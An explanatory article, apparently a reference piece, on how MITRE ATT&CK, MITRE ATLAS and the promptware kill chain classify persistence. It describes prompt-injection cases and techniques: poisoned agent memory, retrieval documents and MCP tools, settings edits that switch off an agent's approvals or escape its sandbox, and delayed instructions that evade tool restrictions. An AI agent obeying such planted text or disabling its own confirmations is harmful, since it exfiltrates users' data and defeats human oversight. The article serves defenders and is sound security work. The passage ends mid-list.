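# Persistence as an attack tactic in MITRE ATLAS and other AI security frameworks

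## What is an attack tactic, and what counts as persistence?

In computer security, persistence is an attacker's goal of keeping access to a system, or control over it, through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. The word has a fixed meaning in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has published since 2015. MITRE calls such a goal a "tactic", and also lists persistence as a tactic in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Other schemes classify attacks on AI by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, or by the weakness they exploit. A defender who looks up a single attack, such as a false entry planted in an AI assistant's memory, may therefore find it under persistence in one scheme and under a different heading in another.

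### Tactics, techniques and procedures

In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) trace the catalogue to a series of war games. From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment called FMX, where its researchers could test tools on a live part of the company's own network. One team played a known attacker and another tried to catch it, on the assumption that the attacker had already got in. To measure how well the defenders were doing, MITRE needed names for what attackers do. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Persistence probably became a separate tactic because ATT&CK began as a description of what happens after a break-in.

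In an ordinary intrusion, a clerk might open an email attachment that starts a program on her Windows computer, and that program obeys the attacker's commands. The attacker would lose this foothold when the clerk shuts the computer down for the night, because the program would stop and nothing would start it again. To prevent this, the attacker adds an entry to a "run key" in the Windows Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. According to MITRE, Windows starts any program that such an entry refers to when the user logs in, with that user's permissions. The attacker's program therefore starts again when the clerk logs in the next morning.

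Administrators usually log in to a Linux server remotely through SSH, which can accept a cryptographic key in place of a password. A file called authorized_keys lists the keys that open a given account. An attacker who adds a key to that file can still log in after the owner changes the password.

ATT&CK describes each of these events at four levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the tactic as the "why" of an action and the technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific "how", and a procedure is what one particular attacker did.

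| Level | Run key on Windows | SSH key on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Persistence | Persistence |
| Technique | Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547) | Account Manipulation (T1098) |
| Sub-technique | Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder (T1547.001) | SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004) |
| Procedure | This attacker's program, under this entry name | This attacker's key, in this account's file |

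Procedures are less tidy than the table suggests, because one procedure can combine several behaviours that ATT&CK lists separately. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a system process and read login credentials from its memory, which involves three such behaviours. MITRE draws its procedure examples from observed intrusions, not hypothetical ones.

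### What the definition requires

MITRE defines persistence as the techniques attackers use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Persistence therefore requires a foothold, an interruption that threatens it, and an action by the attacker that preserves the foothold through the interruption.

Persistence means keeping a foothold in a system, so an attacker who is still scanning a network from outside hasn't reached that stage. An attacker who gets in, copies a database and leaves for good doesn't need persistence.

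MITRE leaves the list of interruptions open, and no technique survives all of them. The run key keeps the attacker's access through a reboot, but not through a clean reinstallation of Windows, which replaces the Registry. The SSH key still works after a password change, but not after an administrator deletes its line from the authorized_keys file. A bootkit operates at a lower level than either, as malicious code in the part of a disk that the computer reads before the operating system loads. MITRE warns that fully removing one may be difficult unless the defender already suspects a bootkit. Calling an attack "persistent" is therefore not very informative without specifying which interruptions it survives.

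MITRE defines the attacker's methods broadly, as "any access, action, or configuration changes" that maintain a foothold. Usually the attacker leaves something altered behind, such as a Registry entry or a new account, but the Persistence column also includes more unusual techniques. Under Power Settings, the attacker stops a machine from hibernating, rebooting or shutting down, which could interrupt their access. Under Exclusive Control, the attacker shuts out other intruders, who could also end the foothold. Under Implant Internal Image, the attacker hides malicious code in a stored image, a template from which a company's cloud software builds new machines. MITRE notes that this could give lasting access if the software is set up to always build from the latest image. The company's own routine then copies the malicious code onto each new machine, and many attacks on AI systems persist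 in much the same way.

MITRE uses much the same definition for other kinds of technology. For industrial control systems, it keeps the wording almost unchanged but adds firmware and project files to the things an attacker might replace. In ATLAS, MITRE describes the attacker as keeping a foothold "via AI artifacts or software".

### One technique, several tactics

An attacker with a stolen password may not need a run key or a planted SSH key to keep access. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) covers the abuse of existing accounts and lists four goals for it: initial access, persistence, privilege escalation (gaining more rights than one started with) and defense evasion. One password could serve all four. Suppose it belongs to a network administrator and works on the company's VPN, the gateway for staff who log in from home. The password lets the attacker in and gives them an administrator's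 rights. Their logins are hard to spot because they look like the administrator's own. The password also still works after the company finds and deletes the attacker's malware.

The real cases on MITRE's page also span several tactics. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, relies mainly on valid credentials for persistence. The Iranian group APT33 has used them for initial access and privilege escalation. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Russian group Sandworm Team used them to gain privileges, move between machines and persist.

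Like Valid Accounts, many persistence techniques also appear under other tactics. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, reproduces the current version of the grid, with tactics as columns and techniques as cells. The Persistence column holds 22 techniques, and at least 13 of them also appear under another tactic. One is the run key's parent technique, since a program that starts automatically can sometimes start with higher privileges.

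ATT&CK permits this because, as Strom and colleagues explain, MITRE treats tactics as "tags". A technique gets one or more tags, depending on what an attacker can achieve with it. If techniques were arranged in a tree, with one place for each, MITRE would have to list Valid Accounts under one goal and hide the others, or write the same entry four times and keep the copies consistent. MITRE did use a tree for sub-techniques, each of which has exactly one parent. Strom and colleagues concede that several parents might sometimes have made sense, but the links would have become too hard to maintain. A sub-technique needn't share all of its parent's tactics. For instance, only some sub-techniques of Scheduled Task/Job can raise an attacker's privileges as well as provide persistence.

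The tags are still editors' judgements, and some look debatable. Many groups on MITRE's page, including Sandworm, used valid accounts to move laterally, yet lateral movement isn't among the four goals in the page's opening sentence. The tactics also change. The main part of the catalogue no longer includes "Defense evasion". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, the notes to version 19, announced the tactic's split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Rees lists Valid Accounts under Stealth, but the text of MITRE's own page still uses the old name.

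Defenders also can't read a tactic directly from logs, because a tactic is the purpose behind an action. A login with a stolen password looks the same whether the attacker is arriving for the first time or returning after a clean-up, and Strom and colleagues warn that the use of an account will rarely justify an alert without more context. The order of ATT&CK's columns doesn't identify the tactic either because, as MITRE points out, the tactics have no fixed sequence, unlike the phases of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain.

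### What a language model keeps

A change can persist in many places on a Windows computer but in far fewer in a language model. Finding those places requires some understanding of how a language model works.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. In training, the developer's software adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training on selected examples or on people's ratings of the model's answers. It fits the model to a task or brings its behaviour closer to what users want. Deployment is the release of the model into service, after which the weights normally stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

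Each time an application calls a deployed model, it sends text called the context, and the model computes a reply from that text and its weights. The context typically holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the application supplies. The model retains none of this text after the call. A chat seems continuous only because the application saves the conversation and sends it again with every new message.

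Developers have built ways around this. An agent is a model with software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or sending email. Many agents have a memory, which is a set of notes that the software saves in one session and adds to the context of later ones. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers.

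All of this reaches the model as text, and models have no fully reliable way to tell a user's instruction from one in a document. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of techniques for embedding malicious instructions in a model's input. The injection is direct if the attacker enters it as a prompt, and indirect if the model takes it in from another source, such as a web page or an email, during normal work. The human recipient may not see the injection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* mentions attackers who use invisible Unicode characters to hide injections in ordinary-looking emails.

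According to MITRE, the effects of an injection can last throughout an interactive session. In a chat, the injected text stays in the thread and is sent to the model again with each message. A new chat with no stored link to the old one does not include that text, and the model is the same as before because its weights never changed.

Attackers face a similar problem with VMware's ESXi, software that runs virtual machines. MITRE explains that ESXi keeps most of its files in working memory, so changes to them are lost at a reboot, and that attackers get around this by using installation bundles, which survive. Similarly, an attacker who wants to outlast a chat session needs something stored that holds the change and brings it back, which we can call a "carrier". The carrier may be a saved chat thread, a memory entry, an indexed document, a settings file, a tool that the agent uses, or the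 model's weights.

Suppose an email contains hidden text that tells an assistant to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant has no memory, the attacker gets the invoices from that session and needs another successful injection to get more, which is repeated entry rather than persistence. But suppose the hidden text also gets the assistant to save the forwarding rule as one of the user's preferences. Next week the software loads that preference into a new session without any further action by the attacker. The memory entry serves the same purpose as the run key on the clerk's computer, and deleting the email won't remove it. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) lists persistence among the aims for which attackers are already testing prompt injection.

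### AI techniques in the current version of ATT&CK

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" but don't name them in the summary. In Rees's copy of the matrix, two of the new techniques, Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), are clearly attacks on AI systems. Both are under Execution, the tactic of getting the attacker's code to run. The Persistence column has no new techniques or sub-techniques. Version 19 added Query Public AI Services and Generate Content in April, but according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog, those cover attackers who use AI for research or to write lures.

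Prompt injection fits reasonably under Execution if text can count as code. This placement is also consistent with the argument about carriers, since an injection on its own lasts only as long as the context that holds it. If an injected instruction gets an agent to create a scheduled task on a server, an analyst can record the execution as Indirect Prompt Injection and the persistence as the long-established Scheduled Task/Job.

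That works less well when the carrier belongs to the AI system. None of ATT&CK's 22 Persistence techniques has a name that refers to an agent's memory, a document index or a model's weights. MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public reports of real intrusions, so the gap may reflect a shortage of incidents. MITRE may also have left changes of this kind to ATLAS, where it does catalogue them.

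## How does MITRE ATLAS apply persistence to AI systems?

ATLAS includes places where an attack can persist that ATT&CK's Persistence techniques don't name, such as an agent's memory or a model's weights. MITRE (2026) distributes ATLAS as a data file that records which techniques count as persistence. Release 2026.07, with revisions up to 31 July 2026, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, nine of which are under Persistence.

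### How a technique gets its tactic

In the file, a technique's entry has a name, a description, dates and a few other details, but no tactic. The tactic comes from a separate list of links, each with a source, a target and a type. A "specializes" link ties a sub-technique to its parent, a "mitigates" link ties a defence to a technique, and an "achieves" link ties a technique to a tactic. For instance, RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning (T0070) has one "achieves" link, to Persistence (TA0006).

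"Achieves" links work like ATT&CK's tags, so one technique can have several tactics. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, is linked to Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. But only eight of ATLAS's 101 techniques have more than one tactic, whereas most of the techniques under Persistence in ATT&CK do. A missing link in ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that a technique can't serve a tactic, because MITRE may have linked the technique only to its main tactic.

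MITRE ATLAS keeps ATT&CK's definition of the Persistence tactic, but its description of the attacker's methods replaces examples like configuration changes with modified artifacts that the attacker leaves behind, "such as poisoned training data or manipulated AI models".

### The nine persistence techniques

The file has no field for carriers, so the second column below comes from the techniques' descriptions. The dates show when MITRE created the entries.

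| Technique | Carrier | Other tactics | Maturity | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model (T0018) | Model file, including weights and any bundled prompt template | AI Attack Staging | Realized | May 2021 |
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Training data, then the weights | None | Realized | May 2021 |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) | Saved model output | None | Demonstrated | March 2025 |
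| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Indexed document | None | Demonstrated | March 2025 |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | Memory entry or chat thread | None | Demonstrated | September 2025 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Settings file | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | September 2025 |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Email, support ticket or shared document | Initial Access | Demonstrated | October 2025 |
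| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Record in a data source that a tool reads | None | Feasible | November 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) | Tool | None | Realized | March 2026 |

AI Attack Staging, which has no equivalent in ATT&CK, covers preparation for an attack on a particular model.

The maturity labels grade the evidence for a technique's use, not how much damage it does. According to MITRE, "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, such as in an exercise where testers attack with the owner's permission. "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

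ATLAS seems to give a parent technique the label of its best-documented sub-technique, which can mislead readers who check only the parent. It labels Manipulate AI Model as Realized, along with the sub-technique Embed Malware, in which an attacker hides ordinary malicious code in a model file. But it labels Poison AI Model, the sub-technique for altered weights, as only Demonstrated. This difference matters to defenders because a file scanner that finds malicious code won't necessarily detect altered weights.

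Training Data Poisoning has no sub-techniques, and its label probably rests on cases such as the one MITRE calls VirusTotal Poisoning. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Within a short time, someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar. The researchers found that the submitter had used a program called metame to generate mutated copies of one original. Some of the copies wouldn't run but still got the same classification as the real ransomware. A detector trained on such files could learn to flag junk, and the submitter could cause this without access to anyone's detector.

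Self-replicating prompts, which are injections that get a model to repeat them in its output, persist in a less obvious way. If the model drafts email replies, each reply carries the injection to someone else's assistant and leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox, where the first assistant may read it again. The spread to other people's assistants looks at least as much like lateral movement as persistence, but ATLAS had no Lateral Movement tactic when MITRE created this technique in March 2025. MITRE added the tactic that October but hasn't linked the technique to it.

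Several of the techniques overlap, because an attacker can plant the same text in many places. Suppose an agent comes across a sentence that tells it to send the customer list to an outside address. Under MITRE's current descriptions, the placement depends on where the sentence was:

- If it was on a web page that the attacker runs, it is Drive-by Compromise, under Initial Access.
- If the attacker submitted it as a ticket through the company's public help desk, it is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, under Initial Access and Persistence.
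- If it was in a database record that an honest tool looked up, it is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, under Persistence.
- If a malicious tool added it to its own results, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning, also under Persistence.

MITRE doesn't state an explicit rule, but its descriptions suggest that planted text counts as persistence only if it is in something the victim runs or relies on. This would explain why the help-desk ticket counts from the day it arrives, while the attacker's web page doesn't count even if it stays online for a year. If an agent visits the page again, that is a new entry for the attacker, like a second successful injection by email.

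### Changed settings and poisoned tools

An agent's settings file is the carrier in ATLAS that most resembles a Windows run key. When an agent starts, its software reads the file for the model's standing instructions, the tools and documents to make available, and the actions that need a person's approval. An attacker who edits the file changes every later session. MITRE notes that the changes outlast any single agent and affect all agents that share the configuration.

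The same edit can weaken the agent's defences. If an agent normally asks before it deletes files or runs commands, the attacker can turn off that confirmation, so MITRE links Modify AI Agent Configuration to Defense Evasion as well as Persistence. The edit may also contribute to a third tactic, Privilege Escalation, which includes Escape to Host (T0105). There, MITRE describes an attacker who disables an agent's confirmations and can then run tools on the underlying machine instead of in a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. One changed line in a settings file could therefore serve three tactics, although MITRE links Modify AI Agent Configuration to only the first two.

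Poisoned tools are harder to spot because the user may have installed them on purpose. A tool is software that an agent can call, for instance to search a calendar or send an email. Many tools come as servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. A poisoned tool has a harmless stated purpose but also does something harmful, and MITRE distinguishes three places where an attacker can put the harmful part.

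The first is the tool's definition, the text that explains to the model what the tool does and how to call it. An agent may receive a fuller version of this text than the user sees, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. In "tool shadowing", a malicious tool's definition contains instructions that change how the agent uses a trusted tool. This works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, as long as the software puts the definitions of all connected tools into the same context.

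An attacker can also alter the tool's code, which MITRE calls its implementation. The altered code can then cause harm when the model makes a normal call, without the model having to read or obey anything malicious. Finally, an attacker who controls the runtime response, meaning the results the tool sends back, can mix instructions for the model with genuine results.

MITRE's real-world example of a poisoned implementation is an email tool for Postmark, a service that sends messages for other companies' software. The security company Koi reported it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. MITRE describes this kind of tool as sending the message the user asked for while silently adding the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The email arrives as usual, so neither the sender nor the intended recipient has much reason to suspect anything.

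Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the next session uses the same tool. Changing the email account's password doesn't help either if the user gives the tool the new credentials. MITRE also warns that installed copies may continue the behaviour after the malicious package disappears from the public listing. A software repository that takes down a package therefore protects future users, but people who already have the tool must remove it themselves.

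Persistence is only one of five ATLAS tactics in such an attack. MITRE puts the publication of a poisoned tool under Resource Development. An attacker may publish a harmless version first and add the malicious code in an update once people trust it. MITRE calls this a "rug pull" and places it under Defense Evasion, because buyers tend to scrutinise software most closely before they first adopt it. MITRE classes the tool's arrival on the victim's system as Initial Access, its continued influence there as Persistence, and the copying of emails as Exfiltration.

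If an attacker uses an agent tool package only to deliver conventional malware, without tampering with the tool's description or behavior, MITRE suggests that an ordinary software supply-chain label may fit better. ATT&CK then covers how that malware persists.

### Techniques that MITRE places elsewhere

Some techniques look like persistence but belong to a different tactic. MITRE places Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094), for example, under Defense Evasion. Some agents won't use certain tools during any conversation turn in which the context contains untrusted text. An attacker can get around this safeguard with an injection that tells the model to wait for the user's next request before acting. MITRE's classification is reasonable because the delay defeats a check but doesn't carry the instruction through any interruption. The instruction still has to remain somewhere until the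 next request. If it remains in the chat thread, the analyst can also record Thread, a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning, which is under Persistence.

False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) is a more doubtful case. The attacker writes a document that contains what looks like a second document, with its own title, author and date. When the system retrieves the real document, the model treats the embedded part as a separate search result. MITRE classes this as Defense Evasion because it gets past tools that monitor the data. MITRE also notes that nobody can delete the false document directly, because it has no database entry of its own. An administrator would have to work out which real entry contains it. This makes the attacker's change harder to remove, which is close enough to the purpose of persistence to justify listing the technique under Persistence too. In practice, the missing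 listing matters little if the analyst also records the host document as RAG Poisoning, which does count as Persistence.

ATLAS links prompt injection (T0051) only to Execution, which matches its placement in the current version of ATT&CK. But MITRE's description also includes a foothold and effects that last a whole session, so the line between prompt injection and Thread is thin. An injected sentence counts as Execution when the model first follows it and as Persistence when a saved thread reintroduces it. Thread differs from an ordinary chat mainly in that a thread may continue over several sessions or include several users. In a shared Slack channel, for example, one person's malicious message can affect how an agent later responds to everyone else.

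ATLAS differs most clearly from ATT&CK on Valid Accounts (T0012), which it links only to Initial Access and Privilege Escalation, not to Persistence. Yet a stolen key for an AI service could keep working long after the owner closes the chat, and in its description of Thread, MITRE mentions an attacker who uses stolen keys to inject text directly into a user's threads. Similarly, MITRE notes that web session cookies, which keep a user logged in, may remain valid for long periods, but it puts their theft under Credential Access and their use under Lateral Movement.

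MITRE probably leaves conventional persistence techniques to ATT&CK. It links many ATLAS techniques, including Phishing and Escape to Host, to equivalents in ATT&CK, but none of the nine persistence techniques has such a link. In effect, Persistence in ATLAS contains only techniques specific to AI systems. A company that consulted only ATLAS would miss run keys, planted SSH keys and stolen administrator passwords, which work just as well on a server that runs an agent.

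### How the list grew

Only two of the nine techniques predate 2025, and both involve the model or its training data. In March 2025, MITRE added retrieval poisoning and self-replicating prompts, the first techniques on the current list that could persist without changing a model's weights or files.

ATLAS added techniques for attacks on AI agents, including context poisoning and changed settings, in its September 2025 release, which had 66 techniques. MITRE developed the agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents and maintains its own open-source matrix of attacks on them. Zenity presents the additions as a response to agents that work with real systems and data. Discussing the first ATLAS update of 2026, it argues that traditional threat models assume that people start workflows and that applications stay the same. Zenity has a commercial interest in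 this argument, but attackers can persist through memory entries and shared settings files, which a catalogue limited to training data and models did not cover.

ATLAS includes memory persistence, lateral movement, and command and control (the tactic of communicating with compromised systems), although some summaries still say it lacks them. Command and Control dates from April 2024, the Memory sub-technique from September 2025, and Lateral Movement from October 2025.

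In early 2026 the emphasis moved to agents' tools. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes a study of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. It added tool poisoning to ATLAS seven weeks later, on 30 March. The July release lists OpenClaw's own tool-sharing hub among the places where attackers can distribute poisoned tools.

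On 31 July 2026, MITRE divided tool poisoning into three sub-techniques and wrote rules for distinguishing a malicious tool from a legitimate one that retrieves malicious data. It also added Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) as a sub-technique for manipulating a model. Some model files contain, besides the weights, a template that assembles the text sent to the model. An attacker who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every request without changing the weights. The nine persistence techniques now have nine sub-techniques in total, four of them added that day.

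ATLAS is revised frequently, which makes old references unreliable. In July MITRE created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115), with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The older technique that covered models, T0058, is no longer in the ATLAS data file, but *Publish Poisoned Models*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive measures, still describes it as an ATLAS technique. The data file also contains errors. In the entry on stolen session cookies, a link labelled Steal Web Session Cookie uses T0103, the number for Deploy AI Agent. Including the technique's name and the ATLAS release alongside its number would make citations in incident reports more reliable.

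ATLAS and ATT&CK don't always change together. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two and published guidance on moving to the new tactics, but the July release of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A security team that uses both catalogues must therefore decide whether switching off an agent's approvals counts as hiding or as impairing defences.

### Kept access and lasting influence

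MITRE defines persistence as keeping access, but an attacker can use some of the nine techniques without having access to the system. For example, a company's assistant might index a public wiki, and someone might add a page falsely claiming that a rival's product is unsafe. For months, employees who asked about the product would get a misleading answer. The attacker would never have entered the company's network, couldn't see the questions or answers, and would have to edit the page again to change the effect. This is RAG Poisoning, which ATLAS lists under Persistence, although only the attacker's influence on the assistant lasts.

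The wording of the entries reflects the same shift, since the attacker's access survives an interruption in ATT&CK, while in ATLAS it is often a change the attacker made. MITRE writes that the behaviour produced by poisoned data may persist in the trained model, that malicious changes to settings persist beyond the life of a single agent, and that a poisoned tool may provide "persistent influence over the agent's actions". The general definition, which MITRE took from ATT&CK, does not yet reflect these descriptions. The ATLAS definition of Defense Evasion has a similar problem. It refers to avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, yet the tactic includes delayed instructions, which target an agent's own restrictions on tools.

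MITRE could have classified lasting influence under Impact, the tactic for damage to AI systems and data. Impact already includes Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059), in which an attacker poisons part of a dataset to make it less useful and less trusted. Training Data Poisoning may involve the same act, and its description includes degraded performance among the results. It is listed under Persistence because it concerns what the model retains, while Erode Dataset Integrity concerns the damage to the dataset.

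One defence of MITRE's choice is that a foothold can consist of control as well as access, but the wiki page gives an attacker much weaker control than the run key does, and calling both footholds hides that difference. The attacker who wrote the wiki page can make the assistant give a false answer about one product, but they fixed that answer in advance and can't use their control for anything else. The run key also contains a fixed instruction, but the program it starts can take new orders from the attacker every day.

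A better defence is that the same carriers can also provide access in the full sense. Under AI Agent (T0108), a Command and Control technique, MITRE describes an attacker who gets an agent to fetch commands and carry them out with its own tools. The attacker can maintain this control through poisoned context or changed settings. A memory entry that told an agent to check a certain web page every morning and follow the instructions there would be as good a foothold as the malware on the clerk's computer, because the attacker could change the instructions at any time by editing the page.

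On this view, the "achieves" links are mostly defensible, because they record what a technique can do, not what it does in every case. Whether the attacker keeps access or only influence depends on what they plant, which the technique's name doesn't indicate. The Postmark tool falls between the two. It only adds a blind-copy recipient, so the attacker can't use it to issue new commands, but they keep receiving the victim's mail, which is access to data in the ordinary sense.

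Training Data Poisoning fits the Persistence tactic least well. Weights can't open a connection or fetch a web page on their own, so poisoned data gives an attacker continuing control only if they can also reach the finished model, or if the model runs inside an agent whose tools can make those connections. As far as MITRE's account shows, neither was true for the VirusTotal submitter. "Lasting influence" is the accurate description of such cases, even though Persistence is the technique's only tactic.

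The distinction affects how a defender investigates. An attacker needs a channel to keep access, and that channel may leave traces, such as unexpected recipients on outgoing email or an agent that keeps returning to the same unfamiliar page. Blocking the channel limits the damage while the defender searches for the carrier. A false wiki page produces no such traffic, so the defender has to find the page itself, usually after somebody notices a wrong answer, and then work out who relied on the assistant's answers while the page was in the index.

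## Does persistence come at a fixed point in an attack?

Persistence has no fixed place in an attack as MITRE describes it, because MITRE treats tactics as goals that an attacker may pursue in any order, or skip. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, based its 2011 Cyber Kill Chain on the idea that attacks always run in the same order. A fixed order would make it easier for a defender who finds a changed settings file or a false memory entry to work out what the attacker did earlier and what they might do next.

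### The fifth phase of seven

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine on attacking a target. The military calls that process a chain because a failure at any step interrupts all of it. Their version for computer intrusions has seven phases, which fit the example of the clerk and the email attachment well:

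1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds the clerk's name and email address.
2. Weaponization: the attacker hides a remote-control program in a document, with code that exploits a software flaw.
3. Delivery: the attacker emails the document.
4. Exploitation: the clerk opens it, and the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the code installs the remote-control program so that it stays on the computer.
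6. Command and control: the program contacts the attacker's server for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies the company's files.

Persistence belongs to the Installation phase. According to Hutchins and colleagues, intruders can pursue their objectives only after completing the first six phases, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Because the phases occur in order, an analyst who detects an intrusion at one phase knows that the earlier phases must already have succeeded and should reconstruct them.

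Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three attempts by one group. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group gets past the old defences with a new document and new delivery servers, but reuses the exploit, which the defenders now know. By June the defenders have defences at every phase from weaponization to command and control. An attacker who keeps returning must therefore change every step, because the defender can stop the attack by catching any one of them.

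This order suits the intrusions that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010, which arrived mostly through email attachments, websites and USB drives. It suits other attacks less well. For example, an attacker who copies a database in a single session reaches the seventh phase without installing anything.

### The column order in ATLAS

Such a theft is consistent with ATT&CK. MITRE explains that an intrusion might not include every tactic, because an attacker's goals change during an operation.

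ATLAS looks more like a sequence. The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives each of the 16 tactics a numbered position, using links of a type called "sequences". Persistence is sixth, between Execution and Privilege Escalation. AI Attack Staging, the preparation of an attack on a particular model, is thirteenth, after Collection and before Command and Control.

These numbers are probably only there so that software can arrange the columns. They make little sense as a timetable, because attackers would then prepare their attack only after they had broken in, moved between systems and collected data, whereas MITRE notes that they can do some of this preparation offline. Manipulate AI Model is also listed under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, so the same technique would belong at two points seven places apart.

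MITRE's case studies support this reading. MITRE divides each case into numbered steps and labels every step with a tactic. One case concerns malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It starts with AI Attack Staging, when the attacker hides malware in a model file, and then goes back to Resource Development, the second column, when the attacker uploads the file.

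Persistence can even come before Execution. In a case involving Slack AI, the assistant in Slack's workplace chat service, a researcher joined a workspace with an ordinary account and posted a message in a public channel. The message contained the phrase "EldritchNexus API key" and hidden instructions. Slack AI indexed the message, which MITRE labels Persistence. Execution came only when a victim asked the assistant for that key. Slack AI then found the message, followed its instructions, and put the real key from the victim's private channels into a link that would send it to the attacker.

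On the clerk's computer, the attacker's program had to run before it could add a Registry entry. The Slack message needed no such step, because Slack AI's normal indexing stored it. MITRE's case study of the poisoned Postmark tool also puts Persistence first, when the organisation sets up the tool, and Execution second, when someone uses it.

### The promptware kill chain

Schneier and colleagues keep the idea of a chain but rearrange it for language models. They use "promptware" for prompts designed to act as malware, and give it seven stages:

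1. Initial access: a prompt injection enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the prompt "jailbreaks" the model, which means getting it to do things that its training or instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt gets the model to reveal which files, tools and storage it can reach.
4. Persistence: the malicious instructions lodge in memory or in data that the application retrieves.
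5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, agents or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, spends money or runs code.

Reconnaissance is first in Lockheed Martin's chain but third here, because the injected prompt can do it from inside the application. Persistence moves from fifth to fourth.

Schneier and colleagues define persistence as techniques that let malicious instructions survive beyond a single run of the model and keep the foothold across sessions. In the first of two forms, retrieval-dependent persistence, the instructions sit in a source such as an email or calendar entry and return only if the application retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, they sit in long-term memory that the application adds to every conversation. They call the return "guaranteed" in the second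 form, although this means only that the text returns, and the model might still ignore it.

Their table maps 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marks 17 as persistent. The 17 include none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 since then. (One sentence in their analysis gives six for 2024, but the table and another sentence give five.) Nine of the 17 depended on retrieval and six did not. Of the other two, one used a code repository and one lasted only for a session. Of all 36, 22 reached at least four stages, and none reached more than five.

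These figures are weak evidence for a fixed order. All 36 incidents reached the final stage, 19 of them without persistence. In November 2024, for instance, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. The thief had no reason to keep a foothold. Persistence was also missing from five of the 11 incidents that involved lateral movement.

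Schneier and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they make only command and control depend on persistence. Even that dependency rests partly on what they count as persistence. In the Reprompt attack, a malicious link got Microsoft Copilot to keep fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during one session. They count this as persistence, but it doesn't clearly meet their requirement of lasting across sessions. Under a stricter definition, Reprompt would be command and control without persistence.

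The 17 cases also don't show how common persistence is in real attacks. Schneier and colleagues chose prominent incidents, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the increase since 2023 may partly reflect what researchers found interesting to demonstrate. The count is also too low for a defender's purposes because it excludes footholds outside the prompt layer. In attacks on Claude Computer Use and on Devin, a coding agent, the injected prompt led the agent to run ordinary malware, which could then keep a foothold on the machine. The table marks neither attack as persistent, though both would count under MITRE's definition.

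### One OpenClaw attack, tactic by tactic

Real cases can still follow much of the expected order. In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) examined four incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, and could read stored credentials and run commands through them.
- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, and showed that it could run code on users' machines. They also exploited flaws in the sharing site to make it look popular, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
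- A researcher built a web link that changed the agent's settings and broke out of its sandbox with one click.
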